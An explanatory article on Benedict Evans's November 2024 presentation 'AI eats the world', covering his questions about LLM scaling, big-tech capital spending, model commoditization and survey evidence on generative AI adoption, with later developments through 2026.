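# Benedict Evans's 2024 presentation "AI eats the world"

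## What is "AI eats the world", and how was it received?

*AI eats the world* (2024) is a 91-slide presentation on the state of the technology industry by Benedict Evans, an independent analyst. Most of it concerns generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or code on request, and in particular large language models (LLMs). These are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use them to write, answer questions, code and carry out tasks. The best-known LLM product is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Evans asks how much better LLMs will get, what they are useful for and how companies will use them. He openly leaves most of these questions unanswered.

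### Evans and his annual deck

Evans began as a sell-side equity analyst, studying listed companies for an investment bank's clients. He later worked in strategy at the telecoms company Orange and the broadcasters Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans*. In 2014 he joined Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, as a partner and analyst. He left in 2020, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery, and went independent after a period with Mosaic Ventures in London. In *What matters in tech?*, the profile on his site, Evans reports 175,000 subscribers to his weekly newsletter and describes his job as mostly "trying to work out what questions to ask". He also lists Alphabet and Amazon among the companies he has presented to. Both appear in the deck as big spenders on AI, though the slides do little to promote either.

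Evans has made a deck like this almost every year since 2013. He recalls in Benedict's Newsletter (2024) that the early ones dealt with smartphones, because he was a mobile analyst and the industry was in the middle of a platform shift. He uses that term for the change, every 10 to 15 years, in the technology that most new software and companies are built on, from mainframes to PCs, then the web, then smartphones. In the 2023 deck he asked whether generative AI was another platform shift, something more, or perhaps even a path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities). He answered no to the AGI question. A year later, he wrote, "we have a lot more questions", which he sorted into three groups.

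The slides are dated November 2024. In *Presentations*, the list on his site, Evans says he gave the deck as a keynote that month at Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki. *Slush 2024*, a guide to the event, gives its dates as 20 and 21 November and its attendance as about 13,000. Evans announced the deck to his newsletter readers on 26 November as his presentation "for 2025".

The title reuses an old joke of Evans's, a play on Marc Andreessen's *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011), which argued that software companies were "poised to take over large swathes of the economy". Andreessen's main example was the bookshop chain Borders, which handed its online business to Amazon in 2001 because it thought online sales unimportant. A decade later, Borders was collapsing and Amazon was the world's largest bookseller. Andreessen had co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and then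 the venture firm that later employed Evans. Evans had already adapted the phrase once, as "Mobile Is Eating the World", before he went to work for Andreessen, according to Quartz's *Benedict Evans wants you to know that Google is a tiny company*. "Eats" therefore means that a technology takes over how existing industries operate, not that machines take charge.

The two men differ in tone, though. In 2011, Andreessen argued against people who saw a new bubble in internet companies, and he ended by saying where he was putting his money. Evans has a slide that reads "every new tech produces a bubble", and he doesn't say where he would invest.

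### What he says over the slides

Many of the slides have a dozen words, and some have only a quotation. Evans makes the connecting argument aloud, and the best printed record of it is *Beyond the AI hype*, published by Intercom, a customer service software company. It is a lightly edited transcript of a talk he gave at a summit the company ran in October 2024. He used many of the same slides there, but the talk differed from the Slush keynote he gave a month later. He was speaking to people who run call centres, opened with a Jack Lemmon film about an insurance office, and left out nearly all the slides on spending and prices.

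Evans is also less precise with numbers in the talk than on the slides. One slide quotes Dan Bricklin, who created the early spreadsheet program VisiCalc, as saying that it turned 20 hours of work into 15 minutes. In the talk, Evans says two weeks of work became 20 minutes. The transcript is therefore good evidence of what he means by a slide, but a poor source for figures.

### The opening: interest and use

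Evans starts with Bill Gates, who said in March 2023 that only two technology demonstrations had struck him as revolutionary, the graphical user interface and ChatGPT. In the Intercom talk, Evans dwells on what Gates left out, including the internet and the smartphone. Evans thinks the comparison is apt because the graphical interface let people use computers without learning typed commands, and LLMs again widen who can use software and what they can do with it.

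Under the heading "Huge interest, limited use so far", Evans presents surveys showing that many people have tried ChatGPT but few use it habitually. Companies are running trials, and some have put the technology into regular use in parts of the business. Another slide, titled "Wait a minute?", covers the money being invested before the market is proven. The next slide shows the hype cycle, the consulting firm Gartner's curve of inflated hopes and disappointment, with its final stage spelled "Pleacom of Productity". That looks like the mangled lettering that image generators of the time produced when asked for "Plateau of Productivity", and it works as a joke about impressive software that isn't quite right.

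Despite raising this doubt, Evans says that generative AI is the next platform shift and that tech companies will build everything around it, but that beyond this "everything is wide open". The rest of his argument depends on three questions.

### "How far will this scale?"

Scaling, which means improving models by training them with more data and computing power, had worked up to 2024. Evans devotes 25 slides to it, more than to any other part of the presentation. If scaling slows, LLMs are "'just' more software", and companies will build thousands of ordinary products around them. If it continues, a single model might do the job of the 50 programs an office uses today. Evans contrasts Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, who would not "extrapolate three orders of magnitude ahead blindly", with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wanted to allow for the possibility that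 a six-year trend would continue.

Evans gives a better reason in the Intercom talk than the pair of quotations, which doesn't prove much. Nobody has a theory of why LLMs work so well, so nobody can work out what a model 10 or 100 times larger would do. There is no adequate theory of human intelligence either, so nobody can say how far LLMs are from matching it. With earlier technologies, such as the first iPhone, people knew that the product would improve and roughly within what limits.

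Evans then turns to capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Capex was surging at the companies he calls the big four: Microsoft, Amazon (he counts only AWS, its cloud arm), Alphabet and Meta. Others call them hyperscalers, because they run the largest data centres. Meanwhile, the models were getting cheaper and harder to tell apart. Evans sees this as commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable and competition pushes price towards the cost of supply. If he is right, this raises the awkward question of value capture, or which companies keep the profit that the new technology makes possible. He ends this stretch with Michael Corleone's line from *The Godfather Part II* that "you can kill anyone", and applies it to chipmakers and to anyone selling a commodity.

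### "How is this useful?"

Evans compares the question of what LLMs are useful for to an earlier one about image recognition. When it suddenly started working around 2013, he showed it to big companies. They congratulated him but asked why a bank should care, since a bank has no pictures of children petting dogs. He says in the Intercom talk that it took years to find the right level of abstraction, which was to see the breakthrough as one in pattern recognition generally. Banks have plenty of patterns to recognize, such as fraud. In 2024 he thought LLMs still needed a description of this kind. "Predict the next token" (a token is a word or piece of a word) is accurate but doesn't help a manager see what LLMs are useful for, and he marked "reasoning" as "not yet".

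Evans's own stopgap comparison for AI is "infinite interns". For example, a company might want someone to listen to every call to its call centre and note which customers sound nervous. Software can now do this work, which doesn't require an expert but would take more people than anyone would pay for.

The trouble is error. Asked a question, an LLM produces what an answer to such a question would probably look like, and this may or may not be the answer. Evans's cautionary tale is Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer a generous returns policy that did not belong to Air Canada. The customer went to court and the airline had to pay. He sees three ways to cope:

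- make the models better ("Well, duh", the slide adds);
- choose tasks where errors are easy to spot or where no answer is wrong;
- design a product that keeps the raw output away from the user.

The point about choosing tasks explains Evans's list of early adopters. Programmers can spot errors easily, and a marketing team that wants 20 ideas doesn't need a single correct answer. He also lists customer support, with the note "use with caution". For everyone else, he returns to the example of VisiCalc. An accountant who saw a spreadsheet in the late 1970s had to have it, while a lawyer would have found it clever but had little use for it. The surveys were supposed to show whether most office workers in 2024 were more like the accountant or the lawyer.

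### "How do we deploy this?"

Evans argues that companies first absorb a new technology as a feature of what they already sell. New products follow, and startups build separate products for single tasks that large general programs used to handle. Occasionally someone redefines a market. His example of this in the Intercom talk is Uber, which began in 2010 as a way for rich people in tech to order limousines. At mobile industry conferences he attended in the early 2000s, people expected to use location data to send coupons to passing Starbucks customers, and none of them foresaw that it would change what a taxi was.

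Evans also raises a problem with no obvious precedent, which is that people have to invent their own uses for an LLM. With ordinary software, an entrepreneur works out what the user needs and builds screens and buttons for it. An LLM presents an empty box, and Evans doubts that most people will work out what to do with it. He also asks whether the LLM will become one more API, a service that other programs call when they need it, or will sit on top and call all the other programs itself. He leaves this open in the slides. When pressed in the questions after the Intercom talk, he took one of his few clear positions, saying "my default is to say this will be just another API", unless scaling makes the models extremely good.

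On the part's last slide, Evans proposes that every question about AI has one of two answers, "It will work like every other platform shift" or "No-one knows". The first answer covers how to budget for AI and whether to buy from a large vendor or a small one. The second covers how many models there will be and what will happen to the error rate. The scheme is handy for sorting questions but hard to refute, because if one answer turns out wrong for a question, the other is always available.

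### "Meanwhile…"

The last 18 slides of argument barely discuss LLMs. Evans claims that the tech industry gets excited about ideas for 2030 while most software companies are busy with ideas from 2010, and the rest of the economy is still absorbing an idea from 2000, that people might buy things online. He supports this with a series of charts. About 40% of British non-food retail had moved online. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, got a quarter of its revenue and almost all of its free cash flow from advertising. Disney was spending more on content than all European broadcasters combined.

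The commentary does not always match the charts. One caption describes the clothing company Shein as "on track to be" the largest company that sells only clothing, and the chart beneath it lists Shein behind the American group TJX. A few slides later, the presentation describes Shein as already the biggest clothing retailer on earth.

Evans was justifiably cautious about autonomous cars. He charted robotaxi trips in California for Waymo, Cruise and Tesla under the title "Software eats cars?" and wrote that autonomy "might be starting to work". In the 15 December issue of Benedict's Newsletter, he reported that General Motors had given up on Cruise after investing more than $9bn.

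Evans connects this part to the rest with a remark about expertise. Once technology has changed how an industry works, he argues, the remaining questions are for people who know that industry. When the question is whether Chinese carmakers will do in the 2020s what Japanese ones did in the 1980s, his answer is "Ask a car analyst!" In the Intercom talk, he told the customer service managers the same about their own field. He closes with the automatic elevator, which put attendants out of work and which nobody now thinks of as automation.

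Some 40 of the 91 slides contain a question mark.

### Reception

Reactions in the weeks after Slush were friendly and short. Light IT Global (2024), a software company that sent people to Helsinki, called the keynote "without a doubt, the most thought-provoking speech" there. Its summary covers the uncertainty about scaling, the investors who keep spending anyway for fear of missing out, and the users who have to work out for themselves what the product is for. These points closely match the slides and the Intercom talk, which is some evidence that Evans made much the same case at both events. The company was pleased that speakers at Slush would admit their uncertainty.

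On 4 December the blog yewknee recommended the deck as "worth a read and a ponder" and found the slides engaging enough without the video. Evans discussed the deck on Another Podcast. The public record from those weeks consists mostly of short recommendations with a link, and detailed criticism of this edition is scarce. That scarcity is little evidence that Evans was right, because a deck made largely of questions gives critics few claims to dispute, and people who share a link don't usually check the charts.

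In *AI eats the world (Spring 26)*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, topherjaynes (2026) summarized the 2024 message as "Don't dismiss this", which was blunter than Evans had been. The summary left the questions about scaling, usefulness, deployment and business model unsettled.

Evans began publishing twice a year in 2025, according to Business of Software's *AI Eats the World* (2025). He kept the title "AI eats the world" for the May 2025, November 2025 and May 2026 editions.

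## Why was so much being spent on AI, and who would profit?

Evans placed his 20 slides on money inside the part about scaling. Anyone who wanted to learn whether scaling would continue had to buy the chips first. Evans put the combined capex of the three big cloud companies and Meta at about $220bn for 2024, up $90bn in a year, which implies about $130bn in 2023 and growth of nearly 70%. The 2023 figure is consistent with his earlier forecast in *AI and Everything Else* (Evans, 2023) that the three cloud companies would spend about $100bn that year, which leaves about $30bn for Meta.

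### The asymmetric bet

On one slide, Evans explains the surge in spending as "an asymmetric bet": a company that builds too many data centres wastes money, but one that misses the next platform shift can lose its business. He puts a question mark after the claim and adds that fear of missing out may be enough to sustain the spending. Executives at the companies doing the spending have since said much the same. In the May 2026 edition, Evans quotes Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who thinks the risk of under-investing is "significantly greater" than that of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the worst case was to have "pre-built for a couple of years".

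Even that worst case would cost more than it sounds. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If those machines sat idle for two years, the company would lose a third of their useful life, and with it more than a fifth of the whole outlay. And even if each company is right to insure itself, the four together can still build more than their customers will pay for.

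The sums have more than tripled since Evans made the slide. In his newsletter of 3 May, Evans (2026) put spending at close to $400bn for 2025 and plans for 2026 at about $700bn. In his May slides, he put annual capex at about $300bn for the world's telecoms companies and about $1tn for oil and gas. Fitzgerald, who adds up the companies' results every quarter, found that they had raised their plans again by October.

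| Year | Big-four capex | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $130bn | |
| 2024 | $220bn to $225bn | about 70% |
| 2025 | close to $400bn | over 75% |
| 2026 (plans as of October) | $720bn to $740bn | over 80% |

For Amazon, the last row counts all spending, including on warehouses, while Evans's 2024 chart counts only AWS. Fitzgerald counts over $210bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Without Amazon's spending outside AWS, the total would still be more than $180bn, nearly as much as in all of 2024.

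The companies behaved as Evans expected, but the downside is no longer small. In 2024 they could pay for a mistake out of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62bn for the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet also had $924bn of future purchase commitments. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts, "We can fund this plan," and said Amazon would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

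One of Evans's charts compares Microsoft's capital spending as a share of sales with Verizon's. Alongside it, he recalls that phone companies used to build the infrastructure, while software companies had no assets. Investors prized software companies partly because growth cost them so little. By 2025, Microsoft was putting over 30% of its revenue into capital spending, double Verizon's share, according to Philipp Dubach's *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, a response to a later edition of the presentation. Evans returned in 2026 to the worry that companies that spend like phone companies might end up earning like them.

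### Is capital the moat?

Right after the asymmetric bet, Evans quotes "We have no moat", from an internal Google memo that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. A moat is a lasting defence against competitors, and the memo argued that freely available models were catching up with those of Google and OpenAI. If no lab has a secret that keeps others out, perhaps the cost does. A few slides later, Evans writes "If the moat is capital…" over a chart of Nvidia's revenue.

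Evans uses Llama 3.1, an LLM that Meta released in July 2024, as his worked example. His slide lists 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each and 54 days of continuous training. The chips come to $480m, which he rounds to $500m.

The training run used up far less than that, because Meta still owned the chips when it ended. If the chips last four years, or 1,460 days, the 54-day run used 3.7% of their life, or about $18m of hardware. Meta had to spend 27 times that amount on chips before it could start. With the six-year life that Alphabet gives for its servers, the hardware cost of the run falls to about $12m. Neither estimate includes power, staff, buildings or earlier failed runs, so the full cost of making the model was higher.

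Evans blurs these two numbers. Just before the Llama example he quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1bn and that the figure would approach $5bn or $10bn in 2025 and 2026. Those are training costs, so a reader will probably take the "$500m" that follows for one too. The difference affects who can compete, because a lab that has to buy its chips needs half a billion dollars before it starts, while one that can rent them for two months needs much less. Either way, the barrier was rising. Zuckerberg expected Llama 4 to need almost ten times the computing power, and Evans notes that the largest clusters already had 100,000 chips, or $3bn worth at his price.

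The need for capital can keep out startups, but it can't stop the big four from competing with each other. Dubach estimates that a few dozen organizations in the world could risk $500m on a model, which is too few for an open market but far too many for a monopoly.

LLMs also cost money to run after training. Another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but an LLM has to do new computation for each answer. Evans concludes that the old consumer internet plan of "launch free, go viral, work out revenue later" doesn't work for LLMs. This was too strong as a rule about launching, since OpenAI did launch free and go viral, but his warning about prices has proved sound. In his May 2026 newsletter, Evans reported that a $20-a-month subscription to Claude, Anthropic's LLM, could consume hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of computing capacity. Anthropic was moving customers from flat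 monthly fees to usage-based charges. He compared this with AT&T, which launched the iPhone with unlimited data and had to switch to capped bundles by 2010 because its network couldn't handle the demand.

### "90% as good at 5% of the price"

Evans uses three charts to argue that the whole field of AI models is "converging on a commodity". Each plots model quality against price per million tokens in November 2024, with prices ranging from nearly zero to $40. The first, headed "Huge efficiency gains", covers OpenAI's own models, and the others add Anthropic, Google and Meta. Evans presents buyers with a choice between the best model and one that is "90% as good at 5% of the price".

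The price half of that phrase is plain enough. The quality half depends on LMArena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like those of chess players, in which only the gap between two scores has a meaning. If one model leads another by *d* points, the expected share of votes it wins, leaving ties aside, is

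1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The percentage difference between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts, because the scale has no meaningful zero. If one model has 1,300 points and another has 10% fewer, 1,170, the gap is 130 points, and the formula gives the stronger model about 68% of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the gap and the votes unchanged, but the weaker model's score would rise from 90% to 94% of the stronger model's. Subtracting 1,000 from the original scores would lower it to 57%.

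It would have been more accurate to say that the cheap model loses two out of three comparisons and costs a twentieth as much. That description is less favorable, but many buyers would still choose the cheap model.

Greg Linden, who worked on Amazon's early recommendation software, objected that the talk avoids the question of whether small, cheap models are good enough for most uses. The complaint is fair. Evans shows that cheap models exist and gives "best model that fits on the edge" (on phones and laptops rather than in data centres) its own box, but he never estimates how much of the work such models could do. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell from the charts whether the market for expensive models is large or small.

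Evans next considers who would want models to be cheap. "Everyone in tech is giving someone else's business model away for free", he writes, first about Meta and then about Apple. Meta sells advertising and gains if the models its rivals charge for become "commodity infrastructure", so it let others download Llama. Apple sells devices, and if a phone can run a small model and call a larger one only when necessary, the larger model becomes one of many interchangeable services.

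The part of this argument about Meta has weakened. In October 2026 the company told investors that it expected Muse, its current family of models, to become "highly profitable" over several years, which suggests that it doesn't plan to give Muse away. Apple had still stayed out of the spending race in May 2026, and Evans didn't know whether its new chief executive would want Apple to have its own leading model.

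### From question to thesis

In 2024, Evans mostly let the charts and a line from *The Godfather Part II* make the commodity case. He became more definite with each edition. By May 2025 Evans was summing up two years of competition between models as "no apparent defensibility". A year later he had what he called "a provisional thesis", which runs in four steps:

1. A chat window is a poor interface, so general use needs applications.
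2. The AI labs can't build all of those applications.
3. Models are commodities and have no network effects, meaning that a model doesn't become more useful to one customer because others use it.
4. Models will therefore become infrastructure, and innovation will move to the products that other companies build with them.

Evans compares AI to mobile data. He charts the growth in mobile traffic since 2010 beside an index of telecoms shares, and observes that mobile networks became a trillion-dollar industry while other people built the products that used them and captured the value. The comparison depends mainly on LLMs being interchangeable. Phone networks sell nearly identical bits, so the comparison fails if one LLM can do work that another can't.

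Dubach thinks Evans should have taken a position earlier. He finds the "we don't know" framing "fascinating but incomplete" and argues that the evidence already pointed to commoditization, with profit moving to applications. OpenAI's prices had fallen 97% since GPT-3, dozens of models performed similarly, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had shown that about $500m was enough to build a leading model. He adds that consultants were already earning money by installing the technology. Accenture alone expected $3bn of generative AI bookings in its 2025 financial year.

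This case is weak where it relies on falling prices. Prices can fall because competitors undercut each other or because a product costs less to make, and only the first is commoditization. Telling them apart requires looking at the sellers' profit margins. Computers, for example, got cheaper every year for decades while some of the companies that made their parts earned excellent margins.

### What the sellers kept

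Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence against the thesis that AI models have become interchangeable. Fortune (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5bn, up from $4.73bn in the first quarter and $787m a year before, and a positive adjusted operating income. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, Ben Lorica (2026) found from the company's filing for its stock market listing that revenue per dollar of computing had risen from $0.40 to $2.08, and that the five largest customers' share of sales had fallen from 36% to 21%.

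Anthropic's revenue reached $17bn in the third quarter, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Investors still bought the shares, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75tn, about 26 times its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That valuation reflects what shareholders expect Anthropic to earn, rather than profit anyone has made so far.

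OpenAI's record fits the commodity story better. In the May newsletter, Evans cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had missed its internal targets for revenue and users as Google and then Anthropic took business from it. In December a Fortune headline described its revenue growth rate as "reportedly stagnating". Comparisons between the two companies make Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because it reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net, a difference OpenAI has pointed out. If customers can switch labs this quickly, the leader's position isn't very safe either.

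In May 2026 Evans supported his claim that the models are alike with the combined benchmark scores of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and limited the claim to "most general and consumer use". By November the same firm's index had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in second place overall. That 21-point gap between Anthropic and Meta, which both spend billions, is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are a commodity. Lower down, the index looks just like Evans's 2024 chart. Artificial Analysis found in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026) that Muse Ember, Meta's small model, cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, which scored only eight points more.

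Dubach's *Jevons Paradox in AI* (November 2026) explains this split by separating two prices that his earlier article had combined. Researchers at MIT found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rises three- to eighteenfold a year because those models are larger and reason for longer. Evans's charts use price per token, which does not show this increase. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost about $10 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests and used almost three times as many tokens as the median model.

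Business customers have mostly paid for expensive models. Dubach cites figures from the venture firm Menlo Ventures in which open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle 19% of companies' tokens but get 4% of their spending. This is also the closest thing to an answer to Linden, because cheap models already do a fair share of the work but bring in little revenue, at less than a fifth of the average price of the other tokens. Evangelos Simoudis, an investor who discussed the filing with Lorica, doesn't expect that to last. He sees companies trying smaller proprietary models first and beginning to experiment with open-weight ones, including Chinese ones.

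Cheaper tokens alone won't pay for the data centres. If the price falls tenfold and customers buy ten times as much, revenue doesn't change, and Dubach cites economists who estimated that short-run demand is only slightly more responsive than that. He imagines a bank with $2m approved for AI contract review. When the vendor cuts its prices tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2m.

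Actual spending has grown much faster than this example suggests. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold among the companies that the payments firm Ramp tracks. The average price per token must therefore have dropped by more than half. If demand responds to price as weakly as the economists estimate, price cuts can't explain the increase in spending. More likely, the models became able to do work worth paying for, above all in programming.

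Evans replied to all this before the listing, writing on his May slides that demand was far ahead of supply, so the labs could charge according to what the work was worth to the customer, but that "long-term pricing power is unlikely". Sellers of oil or memory chips also earn high margins in a shortage. Anthropic's results are therefore compatible with his thesis while computing capacity stays scarce. That makes the thesis hard to refute but, for now, not very informative. Its weakness is step three, where he treats today's similarity between models as permanent, because the index has already moved against that assumption.

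Who profits will become clearer once the $700bn of new capacity is running and customers can shop around. Shopping around is getting easier. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models in spring 2026, and Amazon immediately announced that it would sell access to them too.

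## How much were people and companies using generative AI?

By spring 2024, roughly a fifth to a third of people online in six countries had tried ChatGPT, but only a few percent used it daily. Evans treats this gap as the main fact about demand, and found a similar gap among workers and big companies. The surveys support his claims about how often people used AI, but they are weaker evidence of why most people didn't use it.

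### Trying it and coming back

The consumer chart came from *What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI in News?* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024), a Reuters Institute study. The polling firm YouGov asked about 2,000 people in each country between 28 March and 30 April 2024 how often they typically used each of a list of AI tools "for any purpose". In Denmark, 35% had used ChatGPT at least once, compared with 32% in the US and 22% in Japan. In the US, 7% used it daily, compared with 2% in the UK and France and 1% in Japan.

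Online panels attract people who are better educated and more engaged than average, so the true figures may have been lower. But many respondents won't have counted AI they used inside a search engine or another familiar program.

Evans's caption, "lots of people have tried it, but few found it useful", goes further than the data. YouGov asked how often people used the tools, and someone who uses a tool once a month can still find it very useful. Deloitte's *Generative AI* (2024) has better evidence on usefulness, from a survey of 4,150 people in the UK aged 16 to 75 in April 2024. Of these, 36% had used a generative AI tool and 4% used one daily. Deloitte asked the least frequent users, about 600 people, why they used it so little. Among them, 23% said the tools weren't helpful, 19% were dissatisfied with the answers and 13% complained of inaccuracy. At least 45% gave only other reasons,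 such as privacy.

Evans uses the same survey to show that "error awareness is still limited". Of the people who had heard of generative AI, 25% agreed that it always gives factually accurate answers, as did 36% of those who had used it. These figures imply that about one in ten of those who had heard of it but never used it agreed. Using an LLM may make people trust it, or trusting people may be more likely to use one. The share among users had fallen from 43% in 2023, according to the news site HRreview.

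### One worker in ten

For use at work, Evans cited *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Bick (spelled "Blick" on his slide), Blandin and Deming (2024). The economists collected 5,014 responses from Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and weighted them to match the official labour force survey. They asked employed people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then on how many days they had done so in the past week. Of these workers, 28.0% used it for work, 24.2% had done so in the past week and 10.6% had done so every day.

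Evans rounds the daily figure to 10% and asks "why do 90% not find it useful?" But about 14% of workers had used AI on some days that week, and presumably found it useful on those days. Another 4% used it less often. The remaining 72% didn't use it for work, and the economists can't say why, because anyone who answered no skipped the rest of the questions.

Among workers whose employers encouraged them to use generative AI, 83% did, against 7% of the rest. Employers may encourage it mainly where it is useful, so the gap doesn't prove that encouragement increases use. Still, workers who don't use AI haven't necessarily judged it useless, since their bosses may never have mentioned it or may have forbidden it.

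| Occupation, August 2024 | Used AI for work | Used it every day in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| Management | 49.0% | 22.3% |
| Business and finance | 41.6% | 16.5% |
| Sales | 24.9% | 7.4% |
| Blue collar | 22.1% | 9.1% |
| Legal and social services | 20.0% | under 2% |
| Office and administration | 19.7% | 6.3% |

The table shows builders and drivers using AI daily more often than office administrators, which would be surprising if true. Some people on a paid online panel may exaggerate, and the groups are small, since the whole table covers about 3,200 workers.

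### Pilots and production

Company surveys are worse, as Evans said in his July 2024 essay *The AI summer*. The question in many of them amounts to whether anyone anywhere in the organization uses AI, and the answer is obviously yes. He preferred a survey by the consulting firm Bain from October 2023 and February 2024, because it separated pilots (trials inside a company) from production (regular use). Companies had plenty of pilots but far fewer systems in production. Coding and marketing were ahead of law and human resources. Evans warned that even "production" meant only that a company used the technology "for something, somewhere".

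Evans also charted an August 2024 Morgan Stanley survey that asked chief information officers when they expected their first LLM project to go into production. A quarter had already launched something, and half did not expect to for at least a year. The answers about future launches are only intentions, and the survey covered only first projects, so a company that had automated one mailbox would count the same as one that had rebuilt its billing. Chevron's chief information officer said in July that "the jury is still out" on whether Microsoft's Copilot assistant was worth its price.

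The third company chart shows Accenture's generative AI bookings, which had grown quickly since 2023. Evans comments that Accenture "now claims more generative AI revenue than OpenAI" but that almost all of it was still pilots. Both claims are weakly supported. Bookings are signed contracts, and the revenue arrives later. His evidence on pilots was a year old. In summer 2023 Accenture had announced $300m of work across 300 projects, an average of $1m each, which is small for a consulting contract with a large company. In his July essay he noted that the total had risen a lot since then and asked "what's the mix?" By November he had an answer, but the slide doesn't give a source for it.

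### Three explanations for the shrug

*The AI summer* gives Evans's argument in more detail. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months because nobody had to buy a device or wait for a network. It also looked finished, since a chatbot will answer anything in fluent prose. Evans thinks this was a trap, because earlier products went through a slow period in which their makers worked out what they were for, while LLMs "went straight to 'it's for everything!'" Most people then tried one, got something wrong or not very useful to them, and left. He suspected that even the active users were partly students, because Google searches seemed to dip in the school holidays. In his view, LLMs are a technology that somebody still had to turn into products.

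The deck's three more specific explanations (VisiCalc, the interns and the empty chat box) lead to different predictions, although they are easy to confuse. There is now enough data to compare them.

The VisiCalc story of the accountant and the lawyer implies that use depends on a person's job. The August 2024 table fits this fairly well, with lawyers and social workers near the bottom for daily use, although managers are unexpectedly at the top. Newer research fits it less well. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that at least one worker in five used generative AI in 80% of occupations, but in most of those occupations fewer than half did. Some people used it for many more tasks than others who did similar work, and measures of how well AI suits a job explained only about half of the variation between workers. In 2026 it is quite normal for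 one accountant to use AI all day and another hardly at all, whereas an accountant who ignored spreadsheets in 1985 would have been unusual.

The work of "infinite interns" has to be checked, so Evans's rule was to start where errors are easy to see. He was right about coding, where he put the efficiency gain at 20–30%. But people took most readily to looking things up, which his rule advises against, because someone who asks an LLM for a fact usually doesn't know the answer and so can't see an error. In August 2024, 49% of those who used AI at work had used it to search for information, second only to writing. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which repeated the six-country survey, found that the share of people who used AI for information each week had risen from 11% to 24% and passed the share who used it to create text, pictures or code.

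Better models explain part of this, and another part is probably that users don't notice the errors or don't much mind them. In a later edition of its UK survey, Deloitte found that a quarter of users had asked generative AI for health advice, and 38% of those believed the information was always accurate. Evans had dismissed Microsoft's attempt to put an LLM into Bing as failed and forgotten, but by mid-2025, 54% of people in the six countries said they had seen an AI-written answer to a search in the past week. He was too pessimistic about search, though AI answers inside an existing search page are the sort of built-in feature he recommended.

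The remaining explanation is the empty chat box, which makes users invent their own uses. Evans had worried about this since 2023, when he wrote that people had to memorize "obscure incantations" like the typed commands of early computers, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. This explanation best fits the differences between people in the same job, because some enjoy working out what a tool can do and others wait to be shown. It also fits Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of American employees, in which those whose managers actively support AI are nearly twice as likely to use it often. However, the evidence is indirect, and employees with supportive managers may simply have jobs with more uses for AI.

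### The adoption puzzle

In *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (May 2025), Evans wrote that between 5% and 15% of people had found a use for generative AI every day, while at least twice as many knew how to use it but did so only about once a week. Social media companies had learned years earlier to look at daily users, because someone who opens WhatsApp once a month hasn't really adopted it. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a former social media founder, always quoted weekly users. Evans said the low daily use might be "a time problem", which better models and new habits would solve, or "a product problem", which they wouldn't. Or chatbots might suit only some people, while everyone else would use the technology inside other software.

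Two months later, *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, was much more optimistic. It doesn't mention Evans, but it addresses the same question. If ChatGPT had spread at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity and the microwave, it would have taken about ten and a half years to reach 30% of Americans. Instead, 30% were using it weekly after about two and a half years.

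In *AI metrics*, written in June 2025, Evans objected that the first Macintosh cost the equivalent of $7,850 and the first iPhone about $800, whereas ChatGPT is a website. This rules out Epoch AI's comparison with the microwave, but not its comparison with Instagram and Spotify, which were also just apps and took far longer than ChatGPT to reach 100 million users.

The two accounts hardly differ on the ratio of daily users to all users. Epoch AI's figures are 160 million daily ChatGPT users in March 2025 and about 500 million total users in April, or roughly one in three. Both accounts are right about what they measure, and which one to use depends on the question. Speed of adoption shows how many people a better product could reach at once. Regular use matters more to a company that needs subscribers. The number of paying ChatGPT users more than tripled between January 2024 and April 2025,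 but their share of all users fell from about 5.5% to 4%.

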